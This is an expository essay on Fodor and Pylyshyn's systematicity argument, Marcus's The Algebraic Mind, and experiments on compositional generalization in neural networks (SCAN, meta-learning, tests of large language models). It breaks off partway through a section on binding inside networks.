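# Jerry Fodor's arguments and skepticism about deep learning and artificial general intelligence

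## The systematicity argument and Gary Marcus's The Algebraic Mind

Jerry Fodor (1935–2017) was an American philosopher of mind who taught at MIT and later at Rutgers University. Two of his arguments still come up in debates about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work people do. He made one of them with the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn in 1988, against neural networks as theories of the mind. In the other, he disagreed with much of his own camp and doubted that computation over symbols could account for judgments of relevance.

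The systematicity argument and *The Algebraic Mind* both draw on Fodor's proposal in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that thinking is operating on inner symbols, which combine much as words combine in sentences. On this view, someone who believes that John loves Mary has a structured expression in the head, with one part for John, one for loving and one for Mary. Fodor's model was the digital computer. A symbolic system, or Classical architecture, computes by operating on symbols built from parts, and its operations depend on how those parts are arranged. For example, a rule that derives "P" from "P and Q" works for any P and any Q because it depends only on the expression's form.

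A neural network, or connectionist network, consists of simple units with weighted connections between them. Each unit adds up the activity reaching it and passes on a signal that depends on the sum. Training on examples adjusts the weights until the outputs are right, without anyone writing rules into the network. A transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is a neural network for sequences. At each position it draws in information from other positions, in proportions that it computes afresh for each input. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is usually a very large transformer trained to predict the next piece of a text. It is a descendant of the networks that Fodor and his co-author criticized.

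### The argument of 1988

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn observe that nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also being able to understand "the girl loves John". This is an example of systematicity, which means that being able to think or understand one thing comes with being able to think or understand its structural variants. They contrast it with learning from a phrase book. A traveler could memorize the English for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" and still not know how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, or that it is raining. Native speakers never know their language in that way. Since understanding a sentence involves having the thought it expresses, thought must be systematic too.

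Fodor and Pylyshyn chose this premise because it is modest. An older argument, which they credit to the linguist Noam Chomsky, began from productivity, the capacity to produce and understand an unbounded number of sentences using finite means. A connectionist could deny that anyone has an unbounded capacity. It is much harder to deny that people who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John." Fodor and Pylyshyn thought the same held for animals, and bet that no one would find an animal that could learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle but could never learn to choose the one with the triangle larger than the square.

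The next step concerns what each kind of system would lead one to expect. Write the thought that John loves the girl as R(a,b), with R for loving, a for John and b for the girl. A symbolic system represents R(a,b) by putting together three symbols in a certain order. It therefore already has every part that R(b,a) needs, and the rule for combining them. One further assumption is necessary, compositionality: the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts and their arrangement, so that "loves" contributes the same thing to both sentences. (Idioms show what happens without it. Knowing "kicked" and "bucket" is little help with "kicked the bucket".)

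A network is under no such constraint. It might have one unit that becomes active for the thought that John loves the girl and another for the reverse, but it could have the first without the second. Using separate units for the parts of a thought does not by itself solve the problem. Fodor and Pylyshyn consider Geoffrey Hinton's proposal that a network have one unit for John-as-agent and another for the-girl-as-patient. If these units are atomic, John-as-agent is no more closely related to John-as-patient than it is to "has a handle". The same problem arises for reasoning. One can wire a network to infer P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q", or to draw such inferences only from premises acquired on certain days of the week. If minds were networks of this kind, such gaps ought to be common, but they are not. Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that the mind is not a neural network at the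 level that psychology describes.

The systematicity argument concerns why minds that understand a sentence also understand its reversal, not whether networks will make mistakes with reversed sentences. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate this with a language that has exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. The simplest way to store this language is probably as a list, with no analysis into a, b and R. A mind with that list would get everything right, but the other three entries would work just as well without bRa. If every mind that speaks the language turns out to have all four sentences, an analysis into two terms and a relation explains why, and the list does not. Correct behavior therefore doesn't show which explanation is right, and no test score alone can settle the 1988 argument, although a bad score would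 show that a network lacks even the behavior to be explained.

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a connectionist cannot simply add the assumption that all networks in living brains happen to be systematic. The connectionist must also supply a mechanism that makes this true, and they held that the only known mechanism was a symbolic architecture. Fodor and Pylyshyn did not object to a network that ran such an architecture. A computer's circuits are themselves a network over which excitation spreads, while the program running on them operates on symbols. The network is then an implementation, the machinery on which a symbolic system runs, and the symbolic description explains the psychology.

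McLaughlin's *Systematicity redux* (2009) states the resulting dilemma for connectionists. If they cannot explain systematicity, their theory of cognitive architecture is inadequate. If they explain it by implementing a language of thought, they have no alternative to the language of thought. The second outcome is a problem only for people who want networks to replace the symbolic theory of mind. An engineer who wants a capable machine could accept it, which is one reason the argument applies less well to AGI than to psychology.

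### Three early replies

Johnson (2004) denies the argument's premise. In *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought*, he argues that natural languages are not systematic at all, if systematic means that words of the same category can replace one another. English allows "John stowed his gear" but not "John put his gear", and "Alice showed Martha the book" but not "Alice described Martha the book". Such cases are widespread, and he holds that redrawing the categories does not remove them. But his examples, which also cover quantifiers, connectives, adjectives and nouns, mostly bring a different word into the sentence, while the 1988 argument needs only that "John" and "the girl" can swap places around the same verb. Pronouns are an exception even to this, since "he loves her" does not yield "her loves he", but a speaker who knows the pronouns can think both that he loves her and that she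 loves him. The premise seems safer as a claim about thought than about grammar, and Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves allowed that nobody knew exactly how systematic natural languages are.

Paul Smolensky, a connectionist cognitive scientist, accepted the premise and tried to meet the challenge. His 1990 paper *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* describes a method that assigns a vector (a list of numbers) to each role in a thought and another to each filler of a role. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, producing a grid of numbers. It then adds together the grids for all the role-filler pairs.

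Take small numbers. Let John be (1, 2) and Mary (3, 1); let the agent role be (1, 1) and the patient role (1, −1). Each row of a grid takes one number of the filler and multiplies it by the role vector:

- John as agent: rows (1, 1) and (2, 2)
- Mary as patient: rows (3, −3) and (1, −1)
- their sum, for "John loves Mary": rows (4, −2) and (3, 1)

With the roles exchanged, the sum for "Mary loves John" has rows (4, 2) and (3, −1), so the two thoughts have different patterns built from the same vectors. The agent of "John loves Mary" can be recovered by multiplying each row of its grid by the agent vector, entry by entry, then adding the products and halving the result. This gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which is the vector for John. A network that can build the first pattern this way has everything it needs to build the second.

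Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, replied that this was not enough. When a symbolic system writes down a complex expression, it also writes down the parts, which can have effects of their own. No cell or group of cells in the summed grid represents John. A calculation can recover his representation, but in their view a part that has to be recovered is not a real constituent. They also required systematicity to follow from the architecture as a matter of law, which the cognitive scientist Robert Hadley identifies as the core of their case. He adds that if they were right, it was doubtful whether any existing connectionist system would do better than Smolensky's.

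Their complaint about constituents seems the weaker of the two. The recovery step is an ordinary network operation, so John's vector does affect what the network does next. The demand for necessity is harder to satisfy, because neural networks don't have to use tensor products, and a designer has to choose them. Goodale and Mascarenhas note that Smolensky agreed that something nearly automatic in a symbolic system takes real ingenuity to achieve in a network.

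Compositional symbols do not guarantee systematicity either, as the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa argued. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues, 2026) retells his argument, which uses the example of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machine has symbols for John, Mary, Jane, loves, hates and fears. Its program lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but not the reverse of any of them. Its expressions are built from parts that keep their meanings, yet it can represent John's loving Mary and cannot represent Mary's loving John.

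Aizawa thought that classicists and connectionists could both accommodate systematicity only by adding an extra assumption, as Ptolemy did to accommodate the fact that Mercury and Venus never appear opposite the Sun in the sky. Ptolemy put the Earth at the center, so he had to assume that the two planets' motions were tied to the Sun's. In Copernicus's model, both planets orbit the Sun inside the Earth's orbit, so they can never appear opposite the Sun.

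The usual answer is that symbolic systems are systematic by default. Goodale and Mascarenhas grant that one can build a symbolic system with gaps, but only by splitting the terms a, b and c into two classes, say a alone and b with c, and writing a rule that allows only the first class in first place. This grammar is more complicated than the complete one, and anyone who proposes it must justify the complication. In a network of unrelated units, a gap adds no complexity. The answer is fair, but it replaces a guarantee with a weaker claim about simplicity. A connectionist who found a type of network in which gaps added complexity could make the same argument. Not every classicist is content with this answer. Phillips and Wilson, whom Goodale and Mascarenhas cite, turned to category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, to determine which symbolic theories must be systematic.

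### What Marcus added

By the mid-1990s, the designers or admirers of several networks had presented them as answers to the challenge. Niklasson and van Gelder (1994) complained in *On being systematically connectionist* that it was generally unclear whether the networks met it. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, asked which of the networks learn what people learn from the same examples, a question that one could settle by running them.

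In *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus (2001) divides symbol manipulation into three abilities. The first is performing operations over variables. A variable is a placeholder, like x in algebra, and variable binding means temporarily assigning a value to it, so that one rule applies to any value. For example, English speakers can add "-ing" to any verb stem, even a newly invented one. The second is building structured representations, in which a phrase such as "the boy on the corner" can fill the same slot as a single name and can itself contain other phrases. The third is distinguishing individuals from kinds. Someone who learns that the neighbor's dog has lost a leg should not revise their beliefs about dogs in general, and should still be able to tell that dog from another that looks just like it.

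Marcus took it for granted that the brain is a network, and he did not argue for abandoning networks. He wanted to know which ones could support the three abilities. His hunch, as he called it, was that the brain contains something like a computer's registers, small memory stores that hold a value until a new one replaces it. He knew of no evidence about the form such registers would take.

The book's third chapter, *Relations between Variables*, has the best-known example. Here are four training items:

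| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 1010 | 1010 |
| 0100 | 0100 |
| 1110 | 1110 |
| 0000 | 0000 |

Marcus gave people examples in which the input was a binary number ending in 0 and the output was the same number. When he asked them for the output for 1111, they said 1111, having learned the identity function, f(x) = x. He chose copying because each new input requires a new output, so memorizing the examples doesn't help. Because every training number ends in 0, the answer 1110 fits the examples equally well. He also trained a standard network of the period on inputs ending in 0, with one input unit and one output unit for each digit and a layer of hidden units between them. Given 1111, it generally produced 1110.

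The reason lies in the training method, back-propagation, which changes each connection weight after each example by

Δw = η · δ · a

Here a is the activity of the unit where the connection starts, δ is an error signal at the unit where it ends, and η is a small constant that sets the speed of learning. The rightmost input is 0 in every training example, so Δw = η · δ · 0 = 0 for each connection leaving it. Those weights keep their initial values, and the network learns nothing about how a 1 in that position should affect the output.

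The output side has a matching problem. For output unit k, the error signal is

δₖ = (tₖ − oₖ) · f′ₖ

where tₖ is the correct output, oₖ the actual one, and f′ₖ the slope of the unit's response at that moment. No other output unit's target or activity appears in the formula. While the first three outputs learn to copy their digits, the fourth gets the target 0 every time and learns to stay at 0. The outputs do share the hidden units, so training one can change what the others receive, but each still has to learn its own connections from the hidden layer. Nothing in the procedure treats the four columns as four cases of one rule.

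Marcus found that the network could fail even when every input unit had been switched on during training. He added an input that set whether the network should copy a number or invert it, turning each 1 into 0 and each 0 into 1. He trained it to invert all sixteen four-digit binary numbers, so that every input unit took both values many times, and to copy only those whose fourth digit was 0. It still could not copy 1111. A network that predicts the next word failed in the same way. He trained it on "a rose is a rose" and on matching sentences about lilies and tulips. Given the opening "a blicket is a", people would supply "blicket", but the network did not, even when its earlier training had included the word in sentences like "the bee sniffs the blicket".

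The network makes no mathematical error, because the chance of a final 1 in its training data is zero. People don't always generalize so freely either. Marcus cites an experiment in which volunteers adapted to false feedback about where they were pointing, and the adaptation faded quickly with distance from the spots where they had received it. For a skill like that, a network that learns each region separately may be the better model.

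The result is also limited to networks that give each digit its own units and weights. A network with a single input unit that can take any numerical value, connected to a single output unit with a weight of 1, copies every number. With a weight of 2, it doubles every number. Training can only choose among functions of this general kind, so a few examples are enough. Marcus counts such a network as an implementation of a rule over a variable, which is again the second horn of the 1988 dilemma. A transformer applies the same weights at every position in a sequence, so the result does not extend to it without further argument.

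### The infants and the rival networks

Adults who look at a table of digits may be reasoning deliberately, but the theory of operations over variables was supposed to cover much more of the mind than deliberate reasoning. In 1999 Marcus and three colleagues published an experiment with seven-month-old infants. Each infant listened for two minutes to three-syllable "sentences" that all followed one pattern. Some heard ABA sentences, such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li", and others heard ABB sentences. The infants then heard test sentences made only of new syllables, half of which followed the familiar pattern. The experimenters measured how long the infants looked at a flashing light beside the loudspeaker, because earlier work suggested that infants attend longer to what breaks a pattern. Infants who had heard ABA sentences did look longer during "wo fe fe" than during "wo fe wo".

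The team tried to rule out simpler explanations for the results. Infants might have noticed only whether a syllable came twice in a row, but they also told AAB from ABB, and both of those contain an immediate repetition. They might have attended only to the last two syllables, and the team had only pilot data, on AAB and BAB, against this possibility. In two of the experiments, all the training syllables began with voiced consonants (like b or d) while the test syllables mixed voiced and unvoiced ones, so infants could not use familiar sound features to tell which test sentence matched.

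Within a year other researchers had proposed at least nine network models of the result, some of them as refutations. Marcus protested that he had been misread. The stated aim of the original report was "not to deny the importance of neural networks" but to find out what properties the right ones must have. Marcus, himself a party to the dispute, then sorted the models by whether they contained an operation that applies to every value of a variable.

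The plain next-word predictor failed when Marcus ran it, for the reasons already given. Altmann and Dienes came closer by adding a second hidden layer and freezing part of the network during the test. Their model learned new sentences faster when these followed the old pattern, which matched the infants' behavior. Marcus and Shoba Bandi Rao then tested another of the model's predictions. After training on sentences like "ga ti ga" and some exposure to "wo fe wo", the model favored "fe wo wo" over "fe wo fe", apparently because it had learned that "wo" comes last. If infants learned the same way, they should look longer at "fe wo fe". They instead looked longer at "fe wo wo", as they would if they had learned the ABA pattern.

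Other models did reproduce the original result, but Marcus found a variable in each of them. Seidenberg and Elman trained a network with an outside teacher that itself applied a rule, outputting 1 if two syllables were the same and 0 otherwise. Shastri and Chang openly implemented rules by having the unit for a position in the sentence fire in time with the units for the syllable that filled it. Dominey and Ramus provided the most telling comparison. They built their model with and without a register-like memory that compared stored syllables with the current one, and only the version with the memory behaved like the infants.

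Shultz's model is harder to classify. It had one input unit for each of the three positions in the sentence, and it represented syllables as numbers (1 for "ga", 3 for "li", 7 for "ni"). Shultz offered it as evidence that an ordinary network could do the task. To Marcus, a unit that stands for "first word" and takes a different value for each word is a variable, and a connection with a weight of 1 is a copy instruction. On his definition that is correct, but a variable in this sense is much less than a language of thought. Three units holding numbers have no grammar and no way to put one phrase inside another. A connectionist could accept variables of this kind and still reject most of what Fodor wanted, so the second ability on Marcus's list, building structured representations, matters more to the 1988 argument than copying does. It is also closer to what Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni later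 tested in networks, with commands that combined familiar words in new ways.

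## Lake and Baroni's experiments on compositional generalization

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued from examples of what people can obviously do, not from experiments. To apply their point to a network, experimenters train it on some combinations of words and then test it on combinations of the same words that it has not seen. Getting these right is called compositional generalization, which describes the network's behavior, not what explains it. Marcus's test with 1111 had the same design, though copying digits is very different from understanding sentences.

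### SCAN

In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017, but usually dated 2018, when it appeared at a conference), Lake and Baroni introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in simplified English, each paired with the actions that carry it out. "Jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP, and "jump around right" becomes RTURN JUMP repeated four times. The commands use only 13 words, and the outputs use only 6 actions. Someone who knows "walk", "walk twice" and "jump" knows enough to carry out "jump twice".

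Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, the standard design for sequences before the transformer. These read a command one word at a time and carry forward a summary of what they have read. The pair tried 180 variants on several splits, that is, ways of dividing the commands into training and test sets. The best variant on each split scored as follows:

| Split | Commands held back for the test | Best accuracy |
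|---|---|---|
| Random | A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Length | Commands needing 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" | Every longer command built on "turn left" | 90.3% |
| "Jump" | Every longer command built on "jump" | 1.2% |

When the commands were split at random, a network trained on only 4% of them got about 93% of the others right. But a random split leaves few real gaps in the training set. Even when the training set held just 2% of the commands, every test command without "and" or "after" had already appeared in it, alone or inside a longer command, eight times on average.

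Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, relate the splits to levels of systematicity that Robert Hadley defined in 1994. A weakly systematic learner handles new sentences as long as each word stays in a grammatical position where it has appeared before. A strongly systematic learner also handles words in positions where they have not appeared before. Vegner and colleagues suspect that the random split tests only the weak kind, while the "jump" split is meant to test the strong kind.

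The networks did better on "turn left" than on "jump" because the action LTURN is also part of "walk left" and many other training commands, so it appeared in long sequences during training, while JUMP appeared only by itself. When Lake and Baroni added eight longer "jump" commands to the training set, accuracy on the rest rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%. A system with a rule for "twice" would not have needed these examples, because "jump" would be one more value for the rule's variable. Even the success on "turn left" was odd, since one network correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

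The length split is harder to interpret because some of the failure came from networks ending their answers too soon. When the experimenters told the best network how long each answer should be, its accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%.

Bastings and colleagues objected in *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) that very simple models could do well on SCAN without generalizing compositionally. Loula, Baroni and Lake added train-test splits in *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018). In one, a network learns "jump around left" and "walk right" and must then work out "jump around right".

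Switching to transformers did not solve the problem. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni trained an ordinary transformer on the "jump" split, and it got 99.27% of the test commands wrong. With a new training method, the same kind of transformer got 0.22% wrong, though it still failed every command in the length split. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports that a specialized system called MIRAGE came close to a perfect score on every split and scored 99.6% over the whole benchmark, after training on randomly generated grammars rather than SCAN itself. Length is still difficult for models trained in more ordinary ways. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026), accuracy on the length split fell as answers grew longer,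 although rewarding correct answers worked better than training on worked examples.

### Meta-learning for compositionality

The method that fixed the "jump" split, meta-learning for compositionality (MLC), was tested mainly on a separate task with invented words. SCAN has only one language, so a network can do well in training by memorizing what each word does. Lake and Baroni gave their network a new language in every training episode, so memorized meanings were useless.

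Each language has four color words and three function words. A color word such as "dax" stands for one colored circle. A function word repeats or rearranges the circles of the words next to it, following a randomly generated rule. The network is never given the rules. It receives 14 study examples, each a phrase with its circles, and a query phrase in a single input. It must produce the circles for the query and also reproduce those for the study examples, which are already in its input. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The network goes through a fixed set of 100,000 episodes many times, and a color word or function word can have a different meaning in each episode.

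The network was a standard transformer with about 1.4 million weights, far fewer than a typical language model has. Lake and Baroni froze the weights for the test, so anything the network learned about the new language had to come from the examples in its input. They had also kept the test language's set of three rules out of training, even with different words and colors.

In English, the test language's function words would be "thrice", which repeats the color before it three times; "surround", which puts the color on its left on both sides of the color on its right; and "after", which swaps whatever stands on its two sides. Take the query "A surround B after B thrice", where A and B are color words:

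- "A surround B" gives A B A.
- "B thrice" gives B B B.
- "after" puts its right side first, which gives B B B A B A.

B plays the part that "jump" played in SCAN. The study examples show it only by itself, never next to a function word.

Lake and Baroni gave the same task to 25 people recruited online, who had no practice languages beforehand. These participants gave the answer the rules require 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when that answer was longer than any in the examples. The network can give different answers to the same query, and a sample of its answers scored 82.4% overall and 77.8% on the longer answers. The most systematic of ten trained networks made no mistakes when it always gave its most probable answer. An ordinary transformer trained only on the 14 study examples got every query wrong.

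People and the network made some of the same kinds of errors. One was treating a function word as another color and giving one circle per word, which accounted for 24.4% of human errors and 56.3% of the network's. Another was failing to swap the two sides of "after", which accounted for 23.3% of people's errors with that word and 13.8% of the network's.

The resemblance is less striking because Lake and Baroni trained the network on these same kinds of mistake. They replaced the correct answer with a mistaken one for a fifth of the training queries, roughly matching the human error rate. They also built a symbolic model that had the correct rules and the same tendencies to err, and it predicted people's answers about as well as the network did. The results show that a transformer can learn a human-like mixture of rule-following and error, but not that it would err this way without such training.

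GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, scored 58% on the task in Lake and Baroni's trial. Goodale and Mascarenhas take this as a sign that broad training on text had not produced the same skill. We can infer little about the models of 2026 from a result this old.

Lake and Baroni wrote that they had "successfully" addressed Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. They also conceded that their method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, and that meta-learning alone will not let a standard network generalize to episodes unlike them.

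### Failures inside and outside the training range

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the version of the network that generalized best, which had been trained only on correct answers. They kept the study examples of the test language and changed the query. Of 100 random queries, the network answered 51 correctly under every assignment of words to colors, 24 under only some assignments and 25 under none.

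The query worked through above is one of those the network answered correctly only some of the time. Lake and Baroni's own test included a near twin, "B surround B after B thrice", which the network had handled. With A as the first word instead, it gave the intended answer in 1,993 of 4,320 cases (46%). Another 1,045 answers fit a second reading, in which "surround" applies last and encloses everything to its right. The language does not strictly allow this reading, because "surround" takes only single color words, but Goodale and Mascarenhas include these answers when they put the network's accuracy at up to 70%. The other 1,282 answers fit no reading.

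Lake suggested to them that the fixed order of the study examples might be causing the problem. Shuffling the examples raised the count to 2,785, or 64%, and to 86% with the second reading included, even though the order of the examples has no bearing on what the words mean.

The color B stands for should not matter either, but the network gave the intended answer in 16% of cases when B was yellow and 62% when it was green. Shuffling raised the rate for yellow to 41%, still far below the other colors.

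Goodale and Mascarenhas then changed the rule itself, replacing "thrice" with other numbers of repetitions. In training, the rules had produced between two and eight circles. The network could not learn to produce a color nine times, or even once, which is the identity function of Marcus's experiment. In episodes with such a rule, it could not even copy answers from its own study examples. When they trained a new network without any rules that produced four circles, it could not reliably learn such rules, even though it had trained on shorter and longer ones.

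In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, a second group, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), examined the 200 validation episodes, which Lake and Baroni had set aside to check progress during training. In 179 of them, the same combination of three operations had already occurred in training, though the words naming the operations could differ. The network could therefore have done well on most of the episodes by recognizing a familiar set of operations and working out which word named which operation. This objection does not apply to the language used in the comparison with people, because Lake and Baroni had excluded its combination of rules from both training and validation.

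Woydt and colleagues also ran the network ten times on every query in these episodes. In the three worst episodes it scored 41%, 52% and 54%. In the worst, it kept confusing a word meaning "twice" with one meaning "thrice". The only study example of "twice" also contained "thrice", but several clear examples showed "thrice" by itself. Woydt and colleagues used a different version of the network from the one that Goodale and Mascarenhas tested, apparently the one trained to make human-like errors. Some mistakes were therefore expected from its training, but errors on a fifth of the training queries would not by themselves lower a score to 41%.

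The obvious defense of MLC is that people are not perfectly systematic either, since they missed about a fifth of the queries in the original experiment. Neither group of critics gave its new queries to people, so nobody knows how far the network falls short of human performance on them. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better, and think it is up to MLC's proponents to find out. It would be surprising if people did much worse because the unfamiliar word meant yellow, or if they could not learn that a word repeats a color once.

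Lake and Baroni had conceded the kind of failure that the network showed with one and nine repetitions. The 25 queries that it never got right count more against MLC, because they use the same rules and study examples on which the network was supposed to have succeeded.

### Extensions, and whether scale helps

MLC has since worked outside language. *Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used puzzles in which colored shapes on a grid move, turn or grow. In one puzzle, an object might rotate because of its shape, shift right because of its color, and grow to the left because of a certain neighbor. The study examples show these changes singly and in pairs, and the query requires all three at once. A transformer with 5.7 million weights, trained by MLC, solved 78% of the test puzzles, and averaged 87% over four ways of dividing the data. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini,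 general-purpose models from 2024 and early 2025, each solved under 3%.

Unlike the general models, the small network had practiced on more than 80,000 puzzles of this type. The test combinations were new to it, but the format and the kinds of change were familiar. Without the study examples that showed changes in pairs, its average fell from 87% to 21%. The result extends MLC to a new subject, but the method still depends on practice. Kazuki Irie and Lake treat that dependence as a strength in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice* (2024), arguing that networks need the chance to practice a skill such as systematic generalization.

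Lake has also helped study how such a network works internally. In *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025) found the parts of a small transformer that infer and apply compositional rules. They confirmed the finding by disabling those parts, described the procedure as a program, and predictably changed the network's answers by editing its internal activity. This work comes closer than any accuracy score to explaining why a network succeeds.

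An early test of whether larger networks could do without special practice was discouraging. In 2022 Qiu, Shaw and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, tested language models with up to 540 billion weights on turning sentences into formal expressions. According to *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023), models given further training on the task generally got no better with size, or got worse. Models that only saw examples in their input improved with size, but smaller models with further training still beat them.

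More recent work is more favorable to neural networks. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, found that standard networks learn to generalize over tasks with a shared compositional structure when they have more data and more weights, provided the training tasks sufficiently cover the range of possible ones. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports a similar result for images. More examples of the same combinations were not enough, but a greater variety of combinations helped.

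Even success on new combinations can overstate a network's ability to generalize. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small transformers to apply several operations to a string of letters, such as sorting it, keeping only the vowels, or picking the most frequent letter. Different sequences of operations can have the same overall effect. For example, if the most frequent letter is a vowel, picking it before or after removing the consonants gives the same result. A test sequence may therefore be new but compute a function the network has already learned.

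When Pruthi and colleagues removed these equivalents from the training set, the accuracy of networks trained only on final answers fell to nearly zero. Networks that were also trained on the intermediate results lost accuracy when operations appeared in positions or pairings that had been rare in training. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that many reported successes of networks trained only on final answers may come from the design of the benchmarks. Such checks require knowing exactly what data a network was trained on, and the training data for large language models is mostly unknown.

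## Whether large language models answer the systematicity challenge

Large language models seldom follow "the dog chased the cat" and then stumble over "the cat chased the dog". Whether this answers Fodor and Pylyshyn depends on what one takes them to have demanded, and the people now arguing about it apply three standards:

- Systematic behavior: the system can handle the structural variants of whatever it can handle.
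- Systematic representation: it handles them by using the same internal parts in a different arrangement.
- Explanation: something about the system accounts for its being systematic, so that a gap would be surprising.

Vegner and colleagues complain that benchmarks mostly measure behavior, although Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument was about representations. They add that a network that behaved systematically without systematic representations would defeat the argument, because it holds that the behavior requires them. Systematic behavior could therefore count for or against the argument, depending on whether systematic representations produce it.

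### The case from behavior

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that language models have undermined an old argument for symbols in the mind. Psychologists inferred these symbols from human abilities such as combining ideas in new ways and learning from a few examples. Neural networks now do much the same on the same tests, so these abilities are no longer good evidence for symbols.

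An informal piece of evidence that language models meet the challenge is that one can write a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes, a combination unlikely to have appeared in its training data. More exact evidence comes from a study of GPT-2, a 2019 model, in which about 67% of the sentences it produced had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared. Small networks trained by meta-learning can also learn a formal language from a few examples, which ordinary training does not achieve.

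Griffiths and colleagues concede large gaps between language models and people. A change in capitalization, spelling or tone can lead a language model to give an unsafe answer to a dangerous request. Language models also learn from trillions of words, while people need perhaps 10 to 100 million, and networks trained on only as many words as people need are less impressive.

They still see a use for symbols. Following the neuroscientist David Marr, they separate the problem a system solves from the mechanism that solves it. Aerodynamics explains why birds can fly, and feathers and muscles explain how they do it. Similarly, logic and grammar may describe the problem a mind solves, while something like a neural network solves it.

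The training data weakens the argument that large language models answer the systematicity challenge. These models learn from text written by people who can think both that John loves Mary and that Mary loves John. A network with no inherent tendency toward systematicity could still learn both from that text. The models' success shows that a network can acquire systematicity from systematic minds, but it doesn't explain how those minds became systematic. Griffiths and colleagues accept part of this point, since they say that networks show these abilities only after training on data generated by symbolic systems.

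Goodale and Mascarenhas go further, arguing that the challenge would remain even if Lake and Baroni's network had generalized exactly as their human participants did, because the challenge is about the system that produces the behavior. Someone who once had a bad experience with a man named Bill may stumble over a sentence about Bill, but the stumble is not evidence of how that person's thoughts are built. A network trained to reproduce it would match the person's performance without necessarily sharing the underlying ability.

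They are right about what Fodor and Pylyshyn asked. But on this reading the challenge predicts no specific failure in a language model, so it is little help in judging whether such a model could become an AGI. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) draws a weaker prediction from the same argument. It holds that networks can behave systematically but do not do so easily, so we should expect some difficulties.

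### Tests of grammar

Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025) claim in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT* that systematic behavior itself is missing. They gave 26 prompts to o3-mini-high, a small OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, and repeated them three times with similar results. The model did well on the easy prompts, such as counting the letter "r" in "strawberry".

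The model did worse when it had to work out the structure of a sentence. One prompt defined "glart" as both a noun for a kind of alien and a verb meaning "to please". This makes "Glarts glarts glart glart glarts" grammatical. It means that aliens whom other aliens please also please aliens. The model accepted this sentence, but it also accepted ungrammatical versions with one or three extra "glarts" at the end. When Murphy and colleagues asked for a sentence that broke a grammatical rule, it gave "Who did who see?", which is a normal question in some contexts.

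The model also judged 16 sentences. It correctly rejected all eleven ungrammatical ones but wrongly rejected three of the five grammatical ones. One of the three was "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul", which is fine if Saul is, say, a pet offered as a prize. In another test, it correctly labeled only one of ten borderline sentences "partially acceptable".

Many people would probably reject the sentence about Saul on first reading. Murphy and colleagues did not give the questions to people, and they acknowledge that their samples were small. Many of the prompts also test explicit knowledge of grammar. One prompt required a sentence that breaks two rules and still makes sense, which a child who understands both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" could not write.

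Language models do better on tests that don't ask for explicit judgments. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe experiments that compare the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that tracks structure should assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is", even though "cabinet" is the nearer noun. Modern models pass a wide range of such tests. Some learned agreement from sentences in which the subject and verb were always adjacent, then applied it correctly when many words separated them.

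Language models may also be able to make explicit judgments about sentences. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) cites a benchmark on which language models judged the acceptability of sentences in several languages much as people do, although open-source models did much worse. OpenAI has replaced o3-mini several times since Murphy and colleagues tested it, so its mistakes are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

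### What researchers have found inside

Applying the standard of representation requires examining the network's internal workings. The basic difficulty is binding. A model given a text about a green square and a blue circle must record which color goes with which shape, and a list of the four features would not do this.

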